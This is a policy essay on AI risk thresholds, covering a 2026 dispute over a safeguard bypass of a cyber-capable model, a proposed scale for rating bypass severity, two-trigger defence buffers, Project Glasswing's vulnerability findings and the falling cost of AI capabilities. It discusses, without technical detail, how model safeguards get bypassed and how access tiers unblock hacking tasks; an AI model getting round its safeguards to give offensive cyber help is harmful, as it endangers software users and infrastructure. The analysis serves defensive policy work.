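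David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said he found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could say that the bypass of a model it had promoted as a "cyberweapon" was not serious (*US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

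The government had other reasons for distrust. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their discussions about the bypass. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, but Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

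Neither side's evidence settled the main disagreement. Anthropic's tests showed what this bypass produced, but not how soon someone might find a more powerful one, and the company thinks someone eventually will. The government published no evidence that the bypass had exposed anything unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic argued that requiring safeguards nobody can bypass would stop every leading developer from releasing new models, but it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

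The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the filter targets one technique and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The outcome therefore doesn't clearly support the argument about availability, which officials had rejected on 12 June. They lifted the controls only after a fix and a review.

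### A scale for judging bypasses

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each bypass on four criteria, most of which depend on access.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Does it measure access? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts, compared with existing tools | Partly, because the comparison is with widely available tools |
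| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | No |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique works within a try or two, with little skill | Yes, it measures the effort and skill an attacker needs |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known and available online | Yes, it measures how easily people can obtain the technique |

None of the criteria measures price in dollars, although a technique that needs many attempts will usually cost more. Capability gain is measured against the tools already available, which explicitly include weaker AI models. The score for an unchanged bypass would therefore fall as competitors released better models, even if an attacker could still do the same damage with it.

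The June proposal left open how to combine the four scores, and that choice would largely determine whether the scale resembles an access trigger or a feasibility trigger. For example, a bypass might unlock Mythos-level hacking, but only a few specialists could find and use it. If the scale averaged the scores, this bypass might rank as moderate, which a supporter of an access trigger would probably want. A supporter of a feasibility trigger would want a very high capability gain to be enough for a severe rating.

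### When access cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a developer cannot recall published weights, so nobody could have done the same with Kimi K2.7. If a threshold triggers only once many people have a capability, it may be too late for any restriction to work.

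Supporters of an access trigger can reply that the rule should be based on who would have access after a planned release. The first open-weight model with a dangerous capability would then cross the threshold before publication, even if few people could use that capability at the time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends something similar, reserving the most intensive pre-release testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. It also warns that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users can modify the model afterwards. This reply only covers releases that a developer plans and a regulator can review, which leaves out theft and developers in countries without such a rule.

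### Baselines that ratchet upward

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than $2 million a year to expected damage, compared with the most dangerous model already available. Ten developers could, one after another, each release a model that just passes, and together they would add $20 million a year. A rule with a fixed pre-AI baseline and a total limit of $10 million a year would stop the sixth release. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can satisfy the first kind of rule by releasing smaller improvements more often.

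A reader of that post worked through an extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three could truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points to the risk.

Companies have tried to guard against this. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI could relax safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably assess one another's models and safeguards, and they note that the least responsible developer would in effect set the standard. Koessler and colleagues warn that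 if companies also count models they only expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

A better reply is to use both baselines for different decisions. The post-AI baseline can show whether one company's restriction would achieve anything, while the pre-AI baseline can show when total risk requires governments to act on the whole industry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* similarly recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. But without a regulator able to act on total risk, each company would still have a reason to go ahead.

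### Noticing the price in time

A developer knows what its own model costs to use, but an access trigger depends on the lowest price available anywhere. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic compared its model's results with those of other models only after Amazon's report. Since even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit, that ability had probably been cheap for some time before anyone checked. An access trigger could be late in the same way, because a series of attacks might be the first sign that the price is low.

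Regular testing would shorten the delay. In the invented case, the price falls by about 82% a year, or 35% a quarter. If evaluators tested the cheapest available models every quarter, a trigger of $1,600 would ensure that the rule took effect before the price reached $1,000. With annual tests, the trigger would have to be about $5,700. This works only while the price falls smoothly. If a new open-weight model caused a sudden drop, evaluators would learn of it in time only if they could test the model before its release.

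## The case for two triggers with preparation in between

A rule for the invented break-in could have one trigger in Year 1 and another in Year 5. After the first demonstration in Year 1, the developer would have to warn water utilities and restrict who can use the model. The utilities would need to have their defences in place by Year 5, when amateurs can afford the attack. Toner made the main argument for splitting the requirements this way in 2025, in response to proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists altogether.

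### Why denial gets harder

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind those proposals. AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, some people will try, society can't reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore prevent wide access to capable models.

Toner's reason is that targeting frontier models differs from targeting a fixed capability. Training a frontier model takes a cluster that may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips, so governments have few sites to watch. But as a fixed capability gets cheaper, more models have it. She says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

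She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. They would intrude on more people each year and catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about regulating developers. It cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 (2020), and warns that a rule tied to an absolute level of capability could someday apply to individual citizens.

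Toner also criticises supporters of open-source AI who argue only that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do. If that is true, somebody has to prepare for the attacks.

### Lengthening the buffer

Toner suggests two ways to gain time for preparation. Limited restrictions can delay when a capability becomes widely available. She values the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Better forecasts can let preparation start sooner. For example, companies run trials to measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner thought in 2025 that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should therefore begin.

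Forecasts and restrictions can both be added to the earlier comparison between L, the time needed to build a defence, and G, the gap. Let F be the warning time that a forecast gives before the first demonstration, and D the delay that restrictions add afterwards. The defence is ready in time if L is no greater than F + G + D. Suppose a utility needs six years to replace its control equipment. The four-year gap for amateurs is too short on its own, but one year of warning and a one-year delay would make up the difference. A crime syndicate can afford the attack as soon as anyone demonstrates it, so G is zero and the utility depends entirely on forecasts and restrictions.

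Toner doesn't claim that this will always work. If AI advances very quickly, society might face several new kinds of attack at once, during economic and political turmoil. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Two triggers therefore add little to a threshold for automated AI research, where there may be no gap between them.

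### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues provide a framework for using the time between the two triggers. They distinguish interventions that change which AI systems exist and who can use them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from whatever systems exist. The same distinction exists in climate policy, between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

In their framework, harm follows a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation works on the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. They suggest three measures against attacks on infrastructure: agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice, networks for sharing information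 about threats, and backup systems with plans for rapid repair.

A water utility might disconnect its pump controls from the public internet, block commands that would push equipment beyond safe limits, and train staff to run the pumps by hand. Training may take weeks and new equipment may take years, so the utility can probably reduce the damage from an attack well before it can prevent one.

Society adapts to some extent without a plan, but Bernardi and colleagues think it usually needs one. In the UK, speed limits, safety campaigns and people's own caution reduced pedestrian deaths.

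### A starting date and a deadline

These views imply a rule with two dates. The first is when the capability is demonstrated or convincingly forecast. From then on, the developer must tell the government and the likely targets, limit the model to vetted users, and give defenders early access. The second is when a specified class of attackers can probably obtain and afford the capability. Defences must be in place by then. Evaluators would revise the second date as they tracked prices and planned releases.

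Most of the people who have to meet that deadline don't work for AI companies. A developer's safety policy can make the developer withhold a model, but it can't make a utility replace its equipment or a health ministry stockpile masks. A government therefore needs to enforce the deadline, or the developer needs to at least attach conditions to early access.

The rule must also specify what happens if the deadline arrives before the defences are ready. If developers had to withhold the capability until every defender had finished, slow defenders could extend the restriction forever, and the rule would become the permanent denial that Toner opposes. If access widened regardless, the deadline would be only a target. One compromise is a single fixed extension, say of a year, during which the government publishes a list of the unfinished work. But an extension binds only developers subject to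 the rule, and a competitor abroad could still end the buffer by releasing the capability.

### The nonproliferation strategy

Toner was replying in particular to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that the major powers should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, as they have done with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Toner takes this to mean denying access indefinitely, and the comparison with those weapons supports her reading.

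Under this strategy, governments would license sales of advanced chips, record every resale and inspect data centres. Chips could check their own location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. Developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their models to detect and refuse malicious requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology with both civilian and military uses spread if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They argue that AI favours attackers in both biology and critical infrastructure. Infrastructure suffers from what they call "patch lag". A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but the software in a power or water system may go years or even decades without fixes, because operators can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment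 works only with the old version. An attacker needs to find only one remaining flaw. If this is right, a buffer of a year or two could end with many of the most important systems still exposed.

Toner answers that tracking chips can't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement. She thinks the same controls could work much better at the frontier, for instance by limiting how many countries can build the largest clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues defend chip controls by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but chip controls can deny a capability permanently only if a given level of performance keeps requiring about the same amount of computing power.

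They could reply that imperfect controls still keep some attackers out, and they credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. Toner would accept part of this. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, they often tell her they want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time. Her own view is close to this.

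The main disagreement is about threats for which no defence will be ready. If defenders need longer than any plausible buffer, adaptation fails, but a restriction may still be better than nothing, even if it becomes more intrusive every year. If the price falls too fast for restrictions to hold, denial fails too, and governments should have spent their effort on limiting the damage.

### Project Glasswing

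In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to the first half of a two-trigger rule. It had found that its new model, Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company did not plan to release the model generally and would give it to defenders instead. The first users were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It later said the project gave defenders "a window of time", which is the same idea as Toner's buffer.

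A buffer like this is useful only if the private model can do something that public models can't. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can write an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into an attack, so Schneier and Epoch could both be right. Defenders may have been able to find many of the flaws with public models, while attackers would have gained more from Mythos.

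According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a version shortly before. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic had survey data from only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Those totals include all the flaws that the partners found and confirmed, whether or not they fixed them.

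Fixing flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies had an easier time fixing their own code. In three weeks, customers used a public Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

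The later figures look worse, although they are hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 open-source findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, called this a "staggering failure". But the 37,966 figure resembles what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, which include every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The count of 217 fixes may also be incomplete. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its ledger showed 202. Maintainers probably fixed several hundred flaws in seven months.

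The trend is more worrying than the ratio, because the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes from early September to early November. Maintainers also spent time on reports that were wrong or trivial. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six low severity.

The time L that a defence takes therefore includes finding a flaw, checking it, writing a patch and getting users to install it. AI greatly shortened the first step, but people still had to do most of the rest. Anthropic recommends precautions that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second form of identification at login, tightening default settings and keeping detailed logs. These precautions also partly address the patch lag that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

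### The rise in disclosed flaws

Figures for large software makers are more encouraging. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux, disclosed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. They disclosed about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the Mythos announcement.

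Glasswing doesn't account for all of the increase. OpenAI started a similar effort, and Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may also explain part of it. Software makers usually disclose a flaw when a patch is ready or a deadline of about 90 days has passed, so most of these flaws probably had patches, though disclosure doesn't prove that a flaw was fixed. Once a flaw is public, anyone who hasn't installed the patch is in more danger, because attackers know where to look.

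VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic is credited with finding and has so far identified two that attackers exploited. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders patched the important flaws first, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

### Did the fixes arrive before the capability spread?

By one measure, the buffer was very short. On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Software makers' usual convention would have given a maintainer who received a report on Glasswing's first day until early July to fix the flaw before it became public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 completed a complex simulated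 attack on a company, although the simulated network had no active defences.

Open-weight models, whose users nobody can monitor or cut off, were further behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, but warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the recent jump by Mythos and GPT-5.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluated a newer Chinese model, which scored 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

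| Comparable model | When outsiders could use it | Days after 7 April | Open-source fixes recorded around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a public service | By 30 April | 23 or fewer | A few examples that Anthropic had named |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own public version with stronger safeguards | 9 June | 63 | 75 serious flaws, as of 22 May |
| An open-weight model at the same level | Not by late July | More than 100 | 202 or 421 flaws of all severities, as of early September |

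The table leaves out fixes that companies made to their own products. If most of the disclosures in Epoch AI's count came with patches, large software makers fixed thousands of serious flaws before an unrestricted equivalent existed, but fixed few of them before GPT-5.5 went on sale. None of these figures show how many users had installed the patches.

Infrastructure operators started preparing late. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, many from fields little represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. By then GPT-5.5 had been public for at least a month. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A single company can start preparations at the first demonstration, but it can't set the deadline,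 because the buffer ends when the first competitor releases an equivalent.

Anthropic has since widened access by task, so users can benefit from the model without being able to direct it freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code but receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals. In one test of 50 hacking tasks on its Opus 5.5 model, safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with defensive access and none for those authorised to simulate attacks. With controls like these, a developer could keep restricting the most dangerous uses after the deadline, at least until an open-weight model caught up.

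### Could biology use the time in the same way?

Biological defences suit this approach less well. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that the US could build resilience to biological weapons after developing the models that make such weapons easier to design. A software company can send a patch to millions of users in a day, but a new vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it. A model that designed a vaccine overnight would shorten only the first step. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a pathogen goes on spreading while defenders work, and that many viruses still have no cure.

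Finding weaknesses is also less useful when nobody can fix them quickly. Glasswing's partners could keep a flaw secret for a few weeks and then fix it. If a model identified the most dangerous possible pathogens, defenders might need years to act on the list, and an attacker could steal it.

Preparation for most biological defences therefore has to start from a forecast rather than a demonstration. Toner's suggestions include antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase vaccine production, and larger stocks of protective equipment. None of these requires knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, so governments can begin before any model crosses a threshold.

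Screening synthetic DNA orders is probably the closest biological equivalent to patching, because much of it runs on software. Vetted researchers could use a private model to search for dangerous sequences that the screening misses, and DNA suppliers could then update their systems, perhaps within weeks. This would protect only against attackers who order from companies that screen.

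## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The buffer that Toner hopes to use for defence lasts only until attackers can afford the capability. How long that takes depends on how far the price has to fall and how fast it falls. Estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 75-fold, mainly because researchers measure different prices and because a capability gets cheaper fastest when it is new.

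### Why the cost falls

Pilz and colleagues model training costs with two functions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a budget of b = f_h(i) computing operations, and algorithms turn that budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time.

The cost of training a model is the number of operations times the price of each, so yearly improvements in the two multiply. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months, while the operations available per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these rates imply that the cost fell about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. Training a model to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall that is close to this estimate.

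Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given investment buys. The access effect closes the gap between feasibility and affordable access for one dangerous capability, but the performance effect lets the largest investors keep discovering new ones, each with its own gap.

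Heim and Pilz hope that a leading developer can use its better model for defence, which depends on the performance effect. But the leader's advantage shrinks if the task has a performance ceiling. Software could recognise over 99% of handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so richer developers gained almost nothing from further investment while everyone else caught up. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, defenders can't rely on having a better model than the attackers.

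The fall in training costs for modern language models is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a best guess of a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

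Most attackers would use a model that someone else had trained, so the cost of running a model matters more to them than the cost of training one. Researchers also have better data on running costs.

### Experience curves and forecasts

Economists commonly extrapolate falling costs in one of two ways. The first is an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is also called Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aeroplanes in 1936. If the percentage is 20%, the 2,000th aeroplane costs 20% less than the 1,000th. The second method assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced, as in Moore's law for computer chips.

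Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and the time-based method on 62 technologies. They forecast later costs using only the data available up to a certain year, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, but the time-based method came close. Production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, the two methods give almost the same forecast. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x grows at a steady rate g, then cost falls at a steady rate of w × g.

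If the use of AI grew more slowly, Wright's law would predict a slower fall in price, while a time-based forecast would stay the same. Under either method, a developer can't do much to keep a dangerous capability expensive by keeping it private. Most of the experience that makes models cheaper probably comes from ordinary uses such as coding, and would accumulate anyway.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied 53 technologies and worked out how wrong cost forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year's change is the average fall plus a random surprise. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first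 term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the true trend.

AI price series cover only about three yearly changes. When a forecast is based on that little data, its typical error four years ahead is about 2.6 times its error one year ahead. A government that needs defences in place by the time attackers can afford a capability should therefore plan for an early date within the plausible range rather than the central forecast.

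### Epoch AI's estimate

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the most direct measurement, an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, the researchers found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cheapest way could be a new model, or an existing one with a different token budget or amount of reasoning.

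The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). Coarser evidence suggests a similar average rate since 2021. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries.

The rate also depends on how recently AI first reached the score. At first, the cost fell by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, but an attacker who buys access still benefits from the lower price.

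Individual cases can differ widely from the average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. If the price had followed the study's average pattern for a new level, it would have fallen only about 140-fold.

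The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, asked how much of the decline came from AI companies selling at a loss. Attackers benefit from subsidised prices as other customers do, but those prices could rise again if investors stopped covering the losses. The cost of running an open-weight model on one's own hardware doesn't depend on developer subsidies in the same way.

### Slower estimates

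Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *The Price of Progress* and found that the cost of a fixed capability fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Their main estimates cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a mathematics competition. When they included every model, the estimates were considerably lower, perhaps because developers also optimise for other things, such as speed.

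Like Epoch AI, they found that the price falls faster at higher levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Capability thresholds normally concern things only the best models can do, so the faster rates are probably the better guide for the first year or two.

Two other studies estimate how the price of models on sale would have changed if their quality had stayed constant, as statisticians do when they measure inflation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to models that people use more, and finds that the price fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, weights all listings equally and finds a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The weighting may explain some of the difference,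 because Zhu found a faster fall when weighting a small subset of models by use.

| Study | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | Three years to 2026 | 13-fold on average, 75-fold for a new score |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, using the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 10-fold |
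| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The lower two figures describe the market as a whole, but an attacker needs only the cheapest model that works. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, and its price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. This is much slower than Epoch AI's estimate. One reason may be that many models had already reached Zhu's levels at the start of the period. Another is that a price per token doesn't capture savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. He had token counts from only one date, for 14 of the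 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, and says his data can't test Epoch AI's result.

Both studies found that developers rarely cut the price of a model after it goes on sale. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models, and half of the total decline came in two months with important releases. An evaluator who tracked only the price of the model that first crossed a threshold would therefore miss most of the fall in the cost of that capability.

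### Chips and the 2026 shortage

Hardware accounts for a fairly small part of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or about 1.4-fold. This is close to the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues cite for 2006 to 2021. To isolate the other causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should carry little profit margin because anyone can offer them as a service. For GPQA Diamond, the total 5.3-fold fall breaks down into roughly 3.2-fold from better algorithms, 1.4-fold from hardware and 1.15-fold from competition.

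Even if computing stopped getting cheaper, the price of a given capability would keep falling, by about 9-fold a year instead of Epoch AI's 13-fold. If the price of computing doubled for a year and providers passed on the whole increase, the capability would still become about 4.5 times cheaper that year. An attacker would have to wait about five months longer for the same price than on the usual trend.

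These calculations are relevant because AI chips and memory were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* page says demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. A shortage might explain why Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but the estimate for such a short period is very uncertain, and Zhu doesn't attribute the pause to chips.

Chips' ability to run agents has also improved faster than their raw speed. According to the same page, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit how quickly a model can generate text. Trends in raw computing per dollar may therefore understate how much hardware improvements lower the cost of an attack.

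A shortage also hinders an attacker less than it hinders a company that wants millions of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents at once, or almost 2 billion cheaper ones. An attacker who needs a few dozen agents has to outbid very few other users.

### From a yearly rate to a gap

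If a capability first costs C₀ and gets cheaper by a factor of r every year, its cost after t years is C₀/r^t. The gap ends when this reaches the attackers' budget, B. Solving for the time gives:

T = ln(C₀/B) / ln(r)

The table applies the formula to three constant rates. The last column uses a rate that slows, as Epoch AI found. It starts at 66% a quarter, falls steadily over two years to 32% a quarter, and then stays there.

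| Fall in price needed | 13-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | Slowing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 100,000-fold | 4.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.2 years | 5.7 years |

For the last column, the natural logarithm of the total fall after t years is about 4.32t − 0.69t² for the first two years. It reaches 5.86 at two years, a 350-fold fall, and then grows by 1.54 a year. With this slowing rate, the gap is shorter than with a constant 13-fold rate if the price has to fall less than about 1,000-fold, and longer if it has to fall further. Professional criminals would therefore get access sooner than the average rate suggests, while people with very little money might have to wait longer.

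The price of the invented break-in starts at $1 million and falls about 5.6-fold a year, so a defence that takes two years to build is ready well before a lone professional can afford the attack. At Epoch AI's rates, the professional could afford it with a budget of $10,000 after 1.4 to 1.8 years, and the same defence would be a few months late. It would still be ready before an amateur with $1,000 could afford the attack, after 2.7 years.

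An error in the yearly rate of price decline usually matters more than an error in the starting price. If the first break-in really cost $2 million, the gap would be only three months longer with prices falling 13-fold a year. If prices fell 6.5-fold a year, the gap for an amateur would grow by a year. At the 71% yearly fall in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the gap would be 5.6 years, and at Zhu's 40% it would be 13.5 years. The last two estimates are probably too long because they are based on prices across the whole market.

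If costs that don't fall, such as equipment, total F, the gap becomes ln((C₀ − F)/(B − F)) / ln(r). If the other costs fall 13-fold a year, an amateur with $1,000 who must spend $500 on equipment waits about three months longer than one who needs no equipment. If the equipment costs $900, the extra wait is almost 11 months.

### Do dangerous tasks follow the benchmarks?

None of these price studies measures a dangerous capability. The cost of such a capability may fall similarly, because general-purpose models can do many kinds of work and cheaper chips reduce the cost of all of it. But questions about mathematics or science usually have a definite answer and take a model minutes, while an attack on a utility may take days and require the model to recover from mistakes.

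Software engineering is closer to hacking, but there is less evidence about its price. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, fell about 4.7-fold a year. They based the estimate on only 13 models, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. They acknowledge that the result is consistent with no progress.

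Cheap models may also do better on benchmarks than on comparable work. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks behind his capability scale and found that six showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% to 32% a year under the statistical method most sensitive to the change. This is because a price index depends on how far apart the models are, as well as their order. If a small model matches an expensive one's score partly because it saw the answers during training, the capability hasn't become as cheap as the score suggests.

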